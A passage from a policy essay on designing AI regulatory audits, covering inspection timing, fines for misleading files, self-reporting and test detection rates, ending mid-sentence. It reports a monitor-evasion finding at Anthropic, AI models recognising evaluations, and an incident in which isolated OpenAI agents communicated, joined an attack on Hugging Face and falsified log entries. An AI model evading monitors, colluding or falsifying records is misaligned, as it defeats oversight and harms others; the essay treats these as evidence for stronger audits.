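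In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz study the more realistic case in which quality changes slowly, so a firm's work today affects whether its product will still be good at the next inspection. Under a fixed calendar, the firm has the least reason to make an effort just after an inspection, when the next one is furthest away. If the regulator inspects only to keep the firm working, the best schedule is random with a constant rate. A firm that passed an inspection yesterday is then as likely to get one tomorrow as a firm last inspected years ago.

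The best schedule can be different if the regulator also values the information itself. A second inspection soon after the first reveals little, because not much will have changed, so evenly spaced reviews keep the regulator better informed. When both information and the firm's effort matter, it can be best to leave the firm alone for a while after each inspection and then inspect at random times. For AI, that quiet period would have to be short, since developers can change a model substantially in a few weeks. OSHA's 36-month exemption for recently inspected workplaces would be far too long.

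The regulator in the running example could get close to a constant rate by drawing one or two systems at random each month and putting them back in the pool immediately. But if each system has a 20% chance of a test each year, about a third of them will go five years without one. The regulator can set a longer maximum interval to catch these, although firms near the limit will be able to guess that a test is coming.

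### When it is better to announce

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear 2006) shows when announced enforcement works better than surprise. If there are only a few police officers for many roads and the fine is low, hiding the officers deters nobody, because drivers will accept the small risk of getting caught. Announcing where the officers are at least stops people from speeding on those roads. With more officers or a higher fine, keeping their positions secret works better, because drivers then slow down everywhere.

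Suppose an AI developer should guard its model against ten kinds of misuse, each safeguard costs 8 million euros, and the regulator has time to test two of them. Failing a test costs the developer 10 million. If the regulator keeps its choice of topics secret, the developer expects to lose only 2 million for each missing safeguard, so it builds none. If the regulator announces the two topics, the developer builds those two safeguards. A surprise test would reveal that two safeguards were missing, but perhaps only after the model had been in use for months.

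If failing a test costs 50 million and the regulator keeps secret which dangers it will test, each missing safeguard costs the developer 10 million on average, so it builds all ten. If the regulator announced its choice, the developer would build only two. Secrecy produces more safeguards than an announcement once the penalty passes 40 million, the same threshold as for a 20% test rate in the inspection game. A regulator that can impose only small fines should therefore consider naming the dangers it cares about most and testing those reliably. It should still keep the individual test questions secret, because a developer could otherwise train its model to pass them without removing the danger.

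### A simulation of reporting between audits

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports a number between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds, which stand for half-years. It could be the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. The firm follows one of five dishonest reporting behaviours. The table shows how long an auditor that checks every third round takes to catch each of them:

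| Behaviour | What the simulated firm does | Average time until the auditor catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Adds 0.05 to every true value | 2.0 rounds |
| Cherry-pick | Makes five estimates and reports the highest | 2.7 rounds |
| Delay | Reports the value from two rounds earlier | 6.4 rounds |
| Attrition | When the true value is low, covers 100 cases instead of 1,000 and adds 0.05 | Never |
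| OffAuditDrift | Adds 0.05 only in rounds without an audit | Never |

Attrition hides exaggeration by shrinking the sample, because the auditor allows for more chance error in smaller samples. For a value near 0.5, the auditor tolerates an error of about 0.03 if the report covers 1,000 cases, but almost 0.1 if it covers 100.

Burnat and Davidson compare this auditor with four others. The first checks a single round, and the second checks four random rounds. The third checks every third round and also rejects any report covering fewer than 500 cases. The fourth starts with two fixed audits and checks every later round if it finds a suspicious gap. Only the minimum sample size catches Attrition, but it would also reject an honest report about a small group of users.

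None of the five policies catches OffAuditDrift, a simple version of what Zou found in American cities. Even the random schedule fails, because in the main experiment the firm learns in advance which four rounds the auditor has drawn. Extra audits after a suspicious gap don't help either, since the firm is honest in the rounds it knows will be audited, so no gap appears.

The result changes when the auditor keeps the draw secret. On average, a firm that exaggerates in every round gets caught after 1.3 rounds, and a firm that guesses the four dates and reports honestly on those dates lasts 2.1 rounds. The auditor caught both in all 30 runs. Guessing is a poor strategy because there are 495 ways to choose four rounds out of 12, and the firm escapes only if it picks the right one.

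This simulation is not evidence about real firms. The simulated auditor always knows the true value, and the firm doesn't weigh costs and penalties or learn from experience. Burnat and Davidson chose many of the numbers to trigger each behaviour, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show what a regulator could achieve. The simulation is still useful because it shows that a random draw loses its value if the firm sees it in advance. A regulator can safely publish its test rate, but it should keep the dates secret until the testers arrive. It could deposit them with an audit office in advance, like the weights of a secret score.

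### Evaluators inside the developer

A regulator can easily run a surprise test on a product that is already on sale, because it can sign up as an ordinary customer. Surprise is much harder when testers need to see a developer's internal systems. In an *embedded assessment*, independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two such assessments.

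In March 2026, an employee of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing one setting could disguise an agent's activity as another program's, so that the monitor ignored it. An evaluator without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably have missed this. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but could not query the model involved.

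Both visits were one-off arrangements with the developer. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may be more willing to invite evaluators when it expects good news. Visits on a fixed schedule avoid this problem but give the developer time to curate documents and influence what employees say. Visits after a serious incident or a jump in capabilities put scarce evaluators where they are most useful, but often only the developer knows about the event, and it has the same reason to stay silent as under an admitted-risk screen.

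Unannounced visits would solve some of these problems, but they are hard to organise. The developer may have to vet the evaluators, give them secure laptops, supervise them and find employees to answer their questions. It might also have to pause a large training run. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, many developers could refuse. Charnock and colleagues add that surprise is less useful when what is being inspected would be hard to change before an announced visit.

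The acceptable amount of notice depends on what the evaluators want to see. Giving 72 hours' notice does little harm to a test of the model itself, because a developer can't retrain a large model in that time. But the developer may be able to restrict an agent's permissions or extend the monitoring of it within an hour. Evaluators who want to know how the permissions and monitoring normally work have to see them before anyone can adjust them, or read records that the developer can't alter afterwards.

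Much of the disruption from a surprise visit comes from preparing for outside evaluators, which the developer can do months ahead. It could vet a pool of evaluators and set up their laptops and accounts without knowing when any of them will come. If surprise visits are still too disruptive, evaluators could announce the visit but wait until the day to choose its subject.

Charnock and colleagues prefer to station evaluators at developers permanently, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Anthropic's chief executive has promised evaluators ongoing access, and OpenAI's has promised them the same kind of access as employees. Evaluators based there could examine a different system every morning, so surprise tests would take very little extra effort. They might also grow too friendly with the developer's staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them or having off-site colleagues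 review their findings.

There aren't enough specialists to place permanent evaluators at every developer. American nuclear plants have at least two resident inspectors each. If the AI Office followed that rule with the 36 people in its evaluation unit, it could cover 18 developers and would have nobody left for other work. Permanent evaluators are realistic only for the few companies with the most capable models, and the others will get visits.

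The AI Office hasn't settled how these visits should work. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites experts to a workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. It asks whether access should be continuous, fixed-term or periodic, but its sample questions don't mention how much notice a developer should get. The workshop should discuss notice too, because a periodic visit whose date and subject the developer knows in advance would be uncomfortably close to TÜV's arrangement with PIP.

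## Penalties for false files and credit for candid ones

A firm fears a test only for what it will lose if the testers find something, whether or not the test is announced. So far, the firm in the running example has lost the same amount whether its file admitted a weakness or hid it. The regulator has been using a single penalty to make the firm both fix faults and report them honestly.

### Why a higher fine can make files less honest

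Under the fixed-rate rule, polishing saves a firm r(1 − x)F on average, where r is the share of weak files that the regulator draws for a targeted test, x is the lottery rate and F is the loss from a detected fault. If r is 30% and x is 15%, roughly the rates when the regulator uses 7 of its 20 tests on the targeted draw and 13 on the lottery, polishing saves about a quarter of F. At a price of 6 million euros, polishing is worthwhile only if F exceeds about 23.5 million. It saves 2.6 million when F is 10 million and 10.2 million when F is 40 million.

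At that point, many firms would rather fix the fault. With a loss of 40 million, a firm expects to pay 12 million if it polishes its file and 16.2 million if it leaves the file weak, so a firm that can repair its system for 8 million does so. But a firm that would have to retrain its model for 20 million polishes its file instead.

### A separate fine for the file

The regulator can add a second fine, M, which the firm pays when a lottery test shows that its file was misleading. A firm that polishes now pays K for the polishing and loses both F and M if the lottery picks it. Leaving the file weak is cheaper as long as

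(r + (1 − r)x)F < K + x(F + M)

which simplifies to

r(1 − x)F < K + xM

With the figures above, 10.2 must be less than 6 + 0.15M, so M must exceed 28 million euros. The firm with the 20 million repair then hands in its weak file and faces a 40.5% chance of a test instead of 15%. The second fine also leads to more repairs, because it raises the most that firms will spend on fixing their systems from 12 million to 16.2 million.

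The table shows how large M has to be at the same test rates:

| Loss from the fault itself | Polishing costs 6 million | Polishing costs 0.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | None needed | 13 million |
| 40 million | 28 million | 64 million |
| 80 million | 96 million | 132 million |

For every extra million in the loss from a fault, M, the fine for a misleading file, must rise by 1.7 million. A parliament that doubles the fine for faults but leaves M unchanged may therefore get worse files.

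A smaller M is enough if the regulator mainly wants repairs. Suppose AI has cut the cost of polishing to 0.6 million, while a repair still costs 8 million. With a loss of 40 million and no second fine, polishing costs 6.6 million on average, so the firm polishes. Setting the second fine, M, at 10 million raises this to 8.1 million, so the firm repairs its system instead. Cheap polishing is therefore less damaging than under the fixed-rate rule alone, where it forced the regulator to give up almost all of its targeting.

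The minimum M depends on the lottery, and rises from 28 million to 108 million if x drops to 5%. The regulator also has to prove that the file was misleading, which is harder than finding the fault. If it succeeds only half the time, M has to be 56 million. Back-checks can expose a false claim even when nobody has found a fault. If they doubled the chance of collecting M to 30%, a fine of 14 million would be enough.

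### What the AI Act charges for a misleading answer

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The same cap applies to breaking the Act's rules, refusing access for a test, and supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission can therefore impose a fine of 28 million euros only on a developer whose turnover exceeds 933 million euros. It can also fine a developer for refusing to answer, as Stan notes.

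Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for a fault and for a false file, but it doesn't state whether the Commission may impose the full amount for each. If it may not, a developer that already expects the maximum for its fault loses nothing more by lying about it, so M would be zero for the developers with the most to hide.

The fines for AI systems are even less suitable. *Penalties and fines*, a guide by the compliance website Sorena, gives a maximum of 15 million euros or 3% of turnover for breaking a provider's main duties. According to *Article 99* (2024), the maximum fine for misleading a notified body or national authority is 7.5 million euros or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A start-up with a turnover of 20 million euros would therefore pay at most 200,000 euros for a misleading file. With a 15% chance of a test,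 this adds at most 30,000 euros to the expected cost of polishing the file, which is unlikely to deter anyone.

Article 99 also covers only information that a firm supplies "in reply to a request". A firm might argue that the fine doesn't apply because it volunteered its file. Authorities can avoid this dispute with little effort by formally requesting every document they will use to decide on a test. Under Article 91, as published by the European Commission, a developer of a general-purpose model remains fully responsible for misleading information that its lawyers supply.

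### The case for letting firms confess

The regulator can also charge firms less if they confess. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proposed that offenders who report themselves should pay a fixed charge equal to what they would expect to lose by staying silent. If the regulator tests 20% of firms and a firm that is caught loses 40 million euros, the charge would be 8 million. Breaking the rules then costs a firm 8 million on average whether or not it confesses, so deterrence stays the same. But the regulator no longer needs to test the firms that have confessed. If 20 of 100 firms confess, it can test 20% of the rest with 16 tests instead of 20, and save 2 million euros.

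The discount for confessing has to be as large as 80% because a firm that stays silent has an 80% chance of escaping punishment. Kaplow and Shavell think that actual discounts are often too small to persuade offenders to confess. They add that some offenders underestimate the risk of being caught, or don't know that they have broken a rule.

For AI, the charge would have to be even lower. Kaplow and Shavell consider harm that an offender has already caused, but a faulty AI system still needs repair after the firm confesses. If the repair costs 5 million, the firm will keep quiet if the charge is more than 3 million. If the repair costs 8 million, the regulator can't charge anything.

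A firm might also admit to a small fault in order to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell cover this case in their appendix, where the saving from a false report must not exceed the expected penalty for lying. The condition for M follows the same logic. Suppose the charge is 1 million for a small fault and 8 million for a serious one. A firm that reports only the small one saves 7 million, so at a test rate of 20% the penalty for the lie must be at least 35 million. Firms that admit only small faults must therefore still face tests. In the general version of the model, the less a firm admits, the more likely a test should be.

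### What American polluters confessed to

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced fines for facilities that report their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a facility can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60 days. It must make the report before the EPA announces an inspection, and it must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule.

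The EPA had earlier declined to promise fewer inspections in return for self-audits, but Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that facilities that disclosed violations were inspected less. Of roughly 631,000 hazardous waste facilities, 325 disclosed a violation in 2001, and doing so cut their chance of an inspection the next year by about four fifths on average. For a representative facility with a recent record of violations, the chance fell from 15.3% to less than 0.1%. The size of the effect is uncertain because so few facilities disclosed anything. The estimate also assumes that state laws granting immunity to facilities that disclose violations affect disclosures but do not directly affect inspections.

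Stafford cites earlier work by Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, who found that over 90% of disclosed violations were minor ones involving reporting and record-keeping. They suspected that some facilities used these disclosures as "red herrings" to keep inspectors away from worse problems. Stafford's results show that this tactic could have worked, though they don't prove that any facility used it.

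Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, also found that regulators moved their attention away from firms that confessed, but the firms that committed to policing themselves as well went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Toffel and Short therefore consider the lighter enforcement justified. Their 2008 working paper, however, found strong evidence of improvement only among facilities with clean records, and none among those with problematic ones. Stafford found that facilities with poor records got the largest reduction in inspections, so regulators may have been most lenient with the facilities that had done least to earn it.

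An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake by exempting firms from the lottery when they confess a fault. In the running example, a test costs a sound firm nothing, so an exemption is worth nothing to it. With a lottery rate of 15%, the exemption is worth 6 million euros to a firm hiding a fault that would cost it 40 million, and that firm would readily confess to a missing form to get it. It is safer to lower the penalty for the reported fault and keep the firm in the lottery. This gives up most of the savings on tests that Kaplow and Shavell describe, but their model assumes that each offender has committed only one offence, while an AI system can have several faults.

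The regulator shouldn't raise a firm's test rate because the firm reported a risk candidly. That would be another way of selecting firms for tests based on the risks they admit, and firms would learn not to report them.

### The rise and end of Performance Track

From 2000 to 2009, the EPA's Performance Track programme openly offered fewer inspections in return for good paperwork. The programme was meant to recognise the country's best environmental performers. *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) describes a 29-page application in which a facility set out its environmental management system, its past achievements, its goals beyond what the law required and its contacts with the local community. A senior manager certified that the facility complied with environmental law.

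The EPA screened the facility's compliance record on paper and admitted it without a visit. It visited fewer than a third of members afterwards. Members became a low priority for routine inspections, and by 2006 fifteen states had agreed to give at least some of them the same low priority.

In all, 783 facilities joined the programme. In 2007, the EPA's inspector general reported that only 2 of the 30 members it checked had met all their commitments, and that some had more compliance problems or toxic releases than their industry's average. The EPA replied that many of the commitments were deliberately ambitious and that members had met more than half of them. Most members in a sample of 40 released less toxic material than their industry's average, so the programme had not simply attracted the worst polluters.

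Coglianese and Nash found no evidence that the programme's members were top performers. Members differed most from similar facilities outside the programme in their fondness for outreach to government and community groups. A regulator reading their applications could easily have mistaken this interest in outreach for good environmental performance.

In March 2009, a new EPA administrator announced the end of the programme, saying it had been developed "in a different era". Critics had questioned its standards for several years, and some officials thought it took staff away from ordinary regulation.

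The privileges had been worth little to members. The EPA estimated that lighter monitoring and greater flexibility would save each facility about $1,350 a year, and in a 2006 survey, regulatory benefits ranked last among twelve reasons for joining. An AI developer would probably value an exemption from live tests far more and put more effort into its application.

### Self-audits and site visits in Norway

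The best evidence on what firms leave out of their own reports comes from an experiment by Norway's environmental regulator. Telle (2012), in *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, studied about 2,000 firms that imported goods such as toys and electronics from Asia. The regulator randomly chose some firms for a visit from an official, who filled in a form, and others for a self-audit, in which the firm filled in the same form itself.

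Over three rounds of audits, the regulator found a violation in 54% of the firms it visited, but in only 30% of those that audited themselves. It had assigned firms to the two kinds of audit at random, so the true rates should have been about the same. If the visits found every violation, the self-audits missed more than 40% of the firms that broke the rules.

The regulator also sent some firms a letter announcing that audits would become much more frequent. Violations were slightly more common among firms that got the letter, although the difference could easily be chance. Telle suspects that firms weren't worried because the regulator usually began with a warning and punished only those that failed to respond. A fine for misleading files would have the same weakness if the first false file led only to a warning, because M would then be zero for any firm that hadn't been caught before.

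Actually being audited did reduce violations. They turned up at 26% of firms audited the year before, compared with 41% of the others. Site visits reduced later violations more than self-audits did, but even self-audits helped, perhaps because filling in the form taught firms the rules. The experiment was small and covered one area of regulation, so the exact figures may not apply to AI.

### Mistakes, lies and excessive disclosure

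Some of the Norwegian firms probably lied, while others may not have known the rules or may have preferred not to find out. The 2012 paper calls the gap "evasive reporting", but in the version published in 2013, Telle uses the more cautious term "under-reporting". An AI regulator will have the same difficulty telling lies from ignorance when a live test contradicts a file. It will punish honest firms if it treats every error as a lie, but fewer firms will look for faults if it excuses every firm that didn't know.

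Kaplow and Shavell point out that, because tests are imperfect, a self-reporting scheme that led every guilty firm to confess would punish only innocent firms for false reports. No real scheme will get every guilty firm to confess, but a fine of 28 million euros needs better evidence than one contradictory test result.

Article 101 sensibly requires intent or negligence. The regulator can ask for the firm's internal test results and check whether they were already bad when the firm wrote the file. As with back-checks, errors are hard to blame on chance when nearly all of them make the system look better. A careless firm might pay part of M and a dishonest one all of it. Firms should also be able to correct a file without penalty until they learn that a test is coming, as under the EPA's policy.

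A large fine for omissions will make some honest firms disclose too much. Their lawyers will add so many warnings that the important one may be hard to find. Kaplow and Shavell note that when reports are expensive to process, it may be better not to collect them for minor offences. An AI regulator could similarly publish a list of serious faults that firms must report, and require each firm to sign a two-page summary of the ones it knows about. If M applied mainly to this summary, burying a warning elsewhere in the file wouldn't protect the firm.

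### Employees who know that the file is false

Polishing a file usually takes several people, and any of them could tell the regulator. An employee can also supply evidence that a live test can't, such as an email showing that managers knew about the fault. Suppose the loss is 40 million euros, the test rates are the same as before, and there is a 10% chance that an employee exposes a polished file, and that the regulator then tests the system and finds the fault. The firm's chance of being caught rises from 15% to 23.5%, and the minimum M falls from 28 million to 3.4 million. This assumes that employees of firms with honest files report nothing. If those employees reported faults just as often, M would have to be 13.5 million, still less than half the original figure.

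Telle suggests that regulators collect comparable information from other companies in the supply chain, which can act like whistleblowers. For AI, these could include contractors that ran a developer's safety tests and companies that build products on its model. Their evidence wouldn't depend on what the developer chose to put in its file. But a competitor or an angry former employee may exaggerate, so a tip should lead to a test, and any fine should be based only on the test results and supporting documents.

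Employees who helped to write a false file may fear punishment, so the regulator has to protect them as well as those who only watched. It is less clear how to treat their employer. Angelucci and Han, in a paper on corporate crime, examine whether a company's penalty should also fall when its employees report wrongdoing. They note that schemes for employee reports are rare and don't treat the company's penalty systematically. A discount after an employee's report might make managers less eager to silence their staff. But if the company can no longer get a discount once an employee has reported, managers have a reason to confess first. For misleading AI files, denying the discount seems better, as long as the regulator also punishes retaliation severely.

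## What a live test must be able to find

A regulator can choose the right system to test and still miss the fault. Most of the calculations so far assume that a live test finds every fault. Under that assumption, the fixed-rate rule finds 9.1 faults a year when firms write honestly. If tests detect only half of the faults, the rule finds about 4.5, and the regulator also needs larger fines to deter firms.

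Poor detection can cancel out good targeting. In the running example, two thirds of the systems with honest weak files are faulty, compared with one fifth of all systems. A test that detects less than 30% of faults is therefore less likely to find a fault in a system with an honest weak file than a perfect test is in a system picked at random.

### What random tax audits missed

The American tax authority's random audits had a large, well-designed sample but missed some of the most important evasion. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) pooled 105,167 of these audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. Auditors found that people had left out 4% of their true income overall, but only 0.6% among the richest 0.01%. The lower figure could mean that the very rich were unusually honest or that the auditors couldn't find what they had hidden.

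To find out which, Guyton and colleagues looked at people who later confessed. After the government began a crackdown on offshore evasion in 2008, thousands of Americans reported foreign accounts for the first time. The tax authority had randomly audited 187 of them before they came forward, and its auditors had noticed the unreported accounts in fewer than five cases. Auditors didn't specifically check for such accounts before tax year 2009, but even after they started, they caught fewer than five of 41. These samples are small, and anyone caught earlier would probably not have confessed later.

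The other large gap was in private businesses whose profits count as their owners' income. Auditors who examined an owner rarely examined the business's own tax return, and found less than 5% of this income unreported. An older programme had audited 4,515 businesses of one common type directly and found about 20% unreported.

Guyton and colleagues added estimates for both gaps. In the audit results alone, the top 1% of earners account for 11.4% of unreported income. The correction raises their share to 20.7%, 33.0% or 44.2%, depending on assumptions about how much money was offshore, what it earned and who owned the businesses that cheated. Total unreported income rises by only 11–29%, so the correction mainly changes who appears to be evading tax.

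The size of the correction is uncertain. Guyton and colleagues (2021) raised the estimate of the top 1%'s unreported income by 50%. The main correction in the 2025 version of their paper instead quadruples the estimate, from 2.3% to 9.2% of the group's true income. This is presumably because it starts from raw audit results, without the tax authority's usual adjustment for what less thorough auditors miss.

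Economists have long disputed that adjustment. Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021), in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter*, report that the most thorough auditors find about three times as much unreported income as average ones. The tax authority therefore multiplies what its auditors find to estimate what the most thorough ones would have found. The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter objected that large discoveries mostly come from thorough auditors and should be multiplied by less, so the study overestimated evasion by top earners.

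Reck and colleagues replied that when an audit finds little evasion, the auditor has often missed a lot, so the amount found needs a larger multiplier. Suppose 10% of auditors find all the evasion in their cases and the other 90% find a fifth of it. Together they find 28% of all evasion, so the average multiplier should be 3.6, but it should be 1 for the thorough auditors' cases and 5 for the others. When Reck and colleagues tried Auten and Splinter's method, estimated evasion by the top 1% did fall, though they considered the method's multipliers arbitrary.

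The argument later moved to the top 1%'s share of all income. In a reply in Marginal Revolution's *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter agreed that the audit data imply little change in this share, but argued that the other side's method raised it anyway. Iselin and Reck (2024), in *Comment on “Income Inequality in the United States”*, countered that random audits miss two thirds of estimated under-reporting, so Auten and Splinter's results depend on what they assume about detection.

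In their 2021 comment, Auten and Splinter accepted that random audits missed much of the offshore and business evasion, and this agreement matters more to a regulator than the dispute. Reck and colleagues blame the audit procedures, not the random selection, so a larger sample would not have solved the problem. Similarly, if an AI regulator tests only what a chatbot says to customers, testing more chatbots will only give it a more precise estimate of the faults customers can see.

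If an AI regulator chose which firms to test using scores trained on weak tests, it would also learn to leave alone the firms whose faults are hardest to detect. The American tax authority similarly trains its DIF score on random audits. Guyton and colleagues suggest that concealment has a fixed cost, which makes it worthwhile only for people with a lot to hide. Large AI developers may also have enough to hide to justify that cost.

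### Products that behave differently under test

A test can also fail because the product behaves differently when tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) cites the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars contained software that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode. The exhaust really was cleaner in the laboratory, so finding the problem required measuring the cars on the road rather than using a better instrument.

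AI models have sometimes recognised that they were being evaluated, so a regulator should compare its test results with records from ordinary use.

### Trading access for data

Regulators and developers often argue about how far testers may look inside a model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what that access is worth. They trained small neural networks to do an auditor's job, and varied three resources:

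- Access ranged from the model's answers alone, through the numerical scores behind them, to the activity in its internal layers.
- Data meant the number of questions or replies the auditor could use.
- Computing power meant the size of the auditor's own network.

They tried every combination on three tasks. For the second and third, they measured how often the auditor rated a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

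| Auditor's task | Models tested | Benefit of more data | Benefit of more access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 if the auditor's network is large enough | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 |
| Detect when a developer reports the model's answer to a different question | 1,500 small classifiers | Little after about 100 questions per model | Score rises from 50% to about 69% on average |
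| Detect a language model's lies | 4 models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 17 points without internal access, 6 points with it | 13 points from the first internal layer, 1 or less from each further one |

The first task resembles an audit of a hiring program. Unequal treatment is a difference between average answers, so the auditor can find it from the answers alone, and looking inside the model adds little. More computing power helped in this task but made little difference in the other two.

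In the second task, an auditor that saw only the model's final answers did no better than guessing, however many questions it asked. It needed access to the model's internal activity. The layer closest to the input was especially useful, probably because it still carries traces of the question the model actually received. A developer could try to fake this activity too, but Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing an answer.

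In the third task, more data could partly make up for less access. With 3,000 replies and no access to internal layers, the auditor scored 90%, slightly below the 92% it reached with 100 replies and access to one layer. With 3,000 replies and one layer, it scored 98%. For one of the four models, Mistral, more data could make up for the missing layers.

These scores fell sharply when the lies changed. The auditor had learned from models that were instructed to lie. With the most data and full access, it scored 99% on new examples of such lies, but an average of 67% on other kinds. On one of those kinds, it did no better than guessing for two of the models. More data often made the results on unfamiliar lies slightly worse, perhaps because the auditor had learned the peculiarities of the familiar ones.

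The first two tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and artificial data, so a regulator can't use their results to decide how many questions to ask a modern chatbot. The reasons behind the results probably apply more widely than the numbers do. The third task used real language models, but only for one kind of audit. None of the tasks tested for dangerous capabilities, and such tests can require far more computing power than a small auditing network. The study's contour charts also show the best of 64 runs, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best.

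Still, the study can help regulators negotiate. If a developer offers more queries instead of internal access, a regulator checking for bias can probably accept, but one that suspects the developer of tampering with the answers should refuse.

### How developers shift effort to visible harms

Developers have a reason to neglect the harms that an audit covers least, and Burnat and Davidson put numbers on this in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*. Their auditor works with statistics that contain deliberate noise, to protect the people in the data. It decides how to divide precision and follow-up work among several harms, and the developer sees this plan before choosing how much effort to put into each harm. In their worked example, the developer minimises the sum over all harms of

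v × e^(−m) + m²/2

Each harm starts at 1. If the developer puts in effort m, the harm falls to e^(−m), at a cost of m²/2. The auditor's plan determines v, a score between 0 and 1 for how visible the harm is. The formula doesn't include how much the harm matters to the public.

In the example, the first of three harms matters three times as much as each of the others. If the auditor divides its attention evenly, v is 0.21 for every harm. If it concentrates on the first, v rises to 0.55 for that harm and drops to 0.05 for the other two.

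| | Importance | Harm left with even attention | Harm left with attention on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | 3 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Second harm | 1 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Third harm | 1 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Total, weighted by importance | | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Total, unweighted | | 2.51 | 2.59 |

Concentrating on the first harm reduces the weighted total by about 5%. But if all three harms mattered equally, the public would be slightly worse off, because the developer neglects the other two. The developer also puts in about a tenth less effort overall.

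A regulator should therefore choose topics by their importance, not by how easy the tests are to run. The model probably overstates how far developers shift their effort, because it assumes they care only about cost and the auditor's attention.

### Six days at OpenAI

The researchers who reviewed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face had a lot of data but little authority. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a review that was planned for two days but took six because OpenAI invited the three reviewers back twice. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested, covering which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they concealed their actions or worked together.

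The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the plans for fixing it. It also left out three things a regulator would badly want to know: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Finding out what the agents might have done would require experiments, but the reviewers couldn't query the main model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal research prototype not intended for release. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model, and told the reviewers that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is an understandable response to a model that has just attacked another company, but it left the reviewers with only the records of what the model had done.

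Those records were incomplete at first. The reviewers couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to request data. They began with about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They didn't get a set that covered most of the relevant activity, about 1,300 transcripts, until their third visit. On that visit they also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although all the cases the reviewers found were small experiments.

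Three people couldn't read that much text, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. The agents made mistakes, such as missing a large amount of data for an early chart. The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. In the running example, half a million euros pays for an entire test.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the review. METR says the report mentions any removal that was important to its conclusions. But METR also acknowledges that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside researchers influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction. A regulator that can demand access has less reason to worry about this, because it doesn't need an invitation.

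Even with these limits, the review was worth doing. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR credits OpenAI with sharing more data when asked. The reviewers might have learned much less if OpenAI had held them to the original two days.

### What to secure before using up a test

The regulator should first write down which fault it is looking for, because that determines what access it needs. For a hiring program, it may need the product and enough test applications. For an AI agent that might evade its safeguards, the regulator will probably need the model, its permissions and logs that neither the developer nor the agent can alter. After an incident, the developer should have to preserve a working copy of the model in a secure place where testers can run experiments.

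Testers also need to be able to change their plans. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and anything else they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse. Under their proposal, developers could remove sensitive information from a report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators would state whether any removal affects the conclusions. A regulator that hires outside testers should put these terms in the contract and name the person who must act on a serious finding.

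Before the test, the regulator should check whether its testers can find the kind of fault it is looking for. It can plant faults in practice models and count how many the testers find. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with access to the model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send the model questions did not. Finding ten out of ten planted faults would be encouraging, but the testers' true detection rate could still be as low as about 74%. Some of the faults should be unlike those the testers have practised on, because the lie detectors did badly on unfamiliar lies.

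All this preparation takes time, so the regulator may have to run fewer tests. That can be a fair trade, since 15 tests that find 80% of faults catch as many faults on average, and deter firms as much, as 20 tests that find 60%. If a developer offers only a short visit with a fixed list of questions, the regulator can accept it as a source of information but shouldn't count it as a live test, or the developer will cite the clean result in its next file.

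## A yearly testing plan and the signs that it is failing

A regulator has to turn these rules into a budget and a calendar. It needs separate plans for high-risk systems such as hiring programs, which are numerous and come from many firms, and for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which come from a handful of developers.

### Dividing 20 tests among 100 systems

The fixed-rate rule used 12 tests on weak files and 8 on the lottery, which leaves none for a serious incident in November. A plan with a small reserve could work like this:

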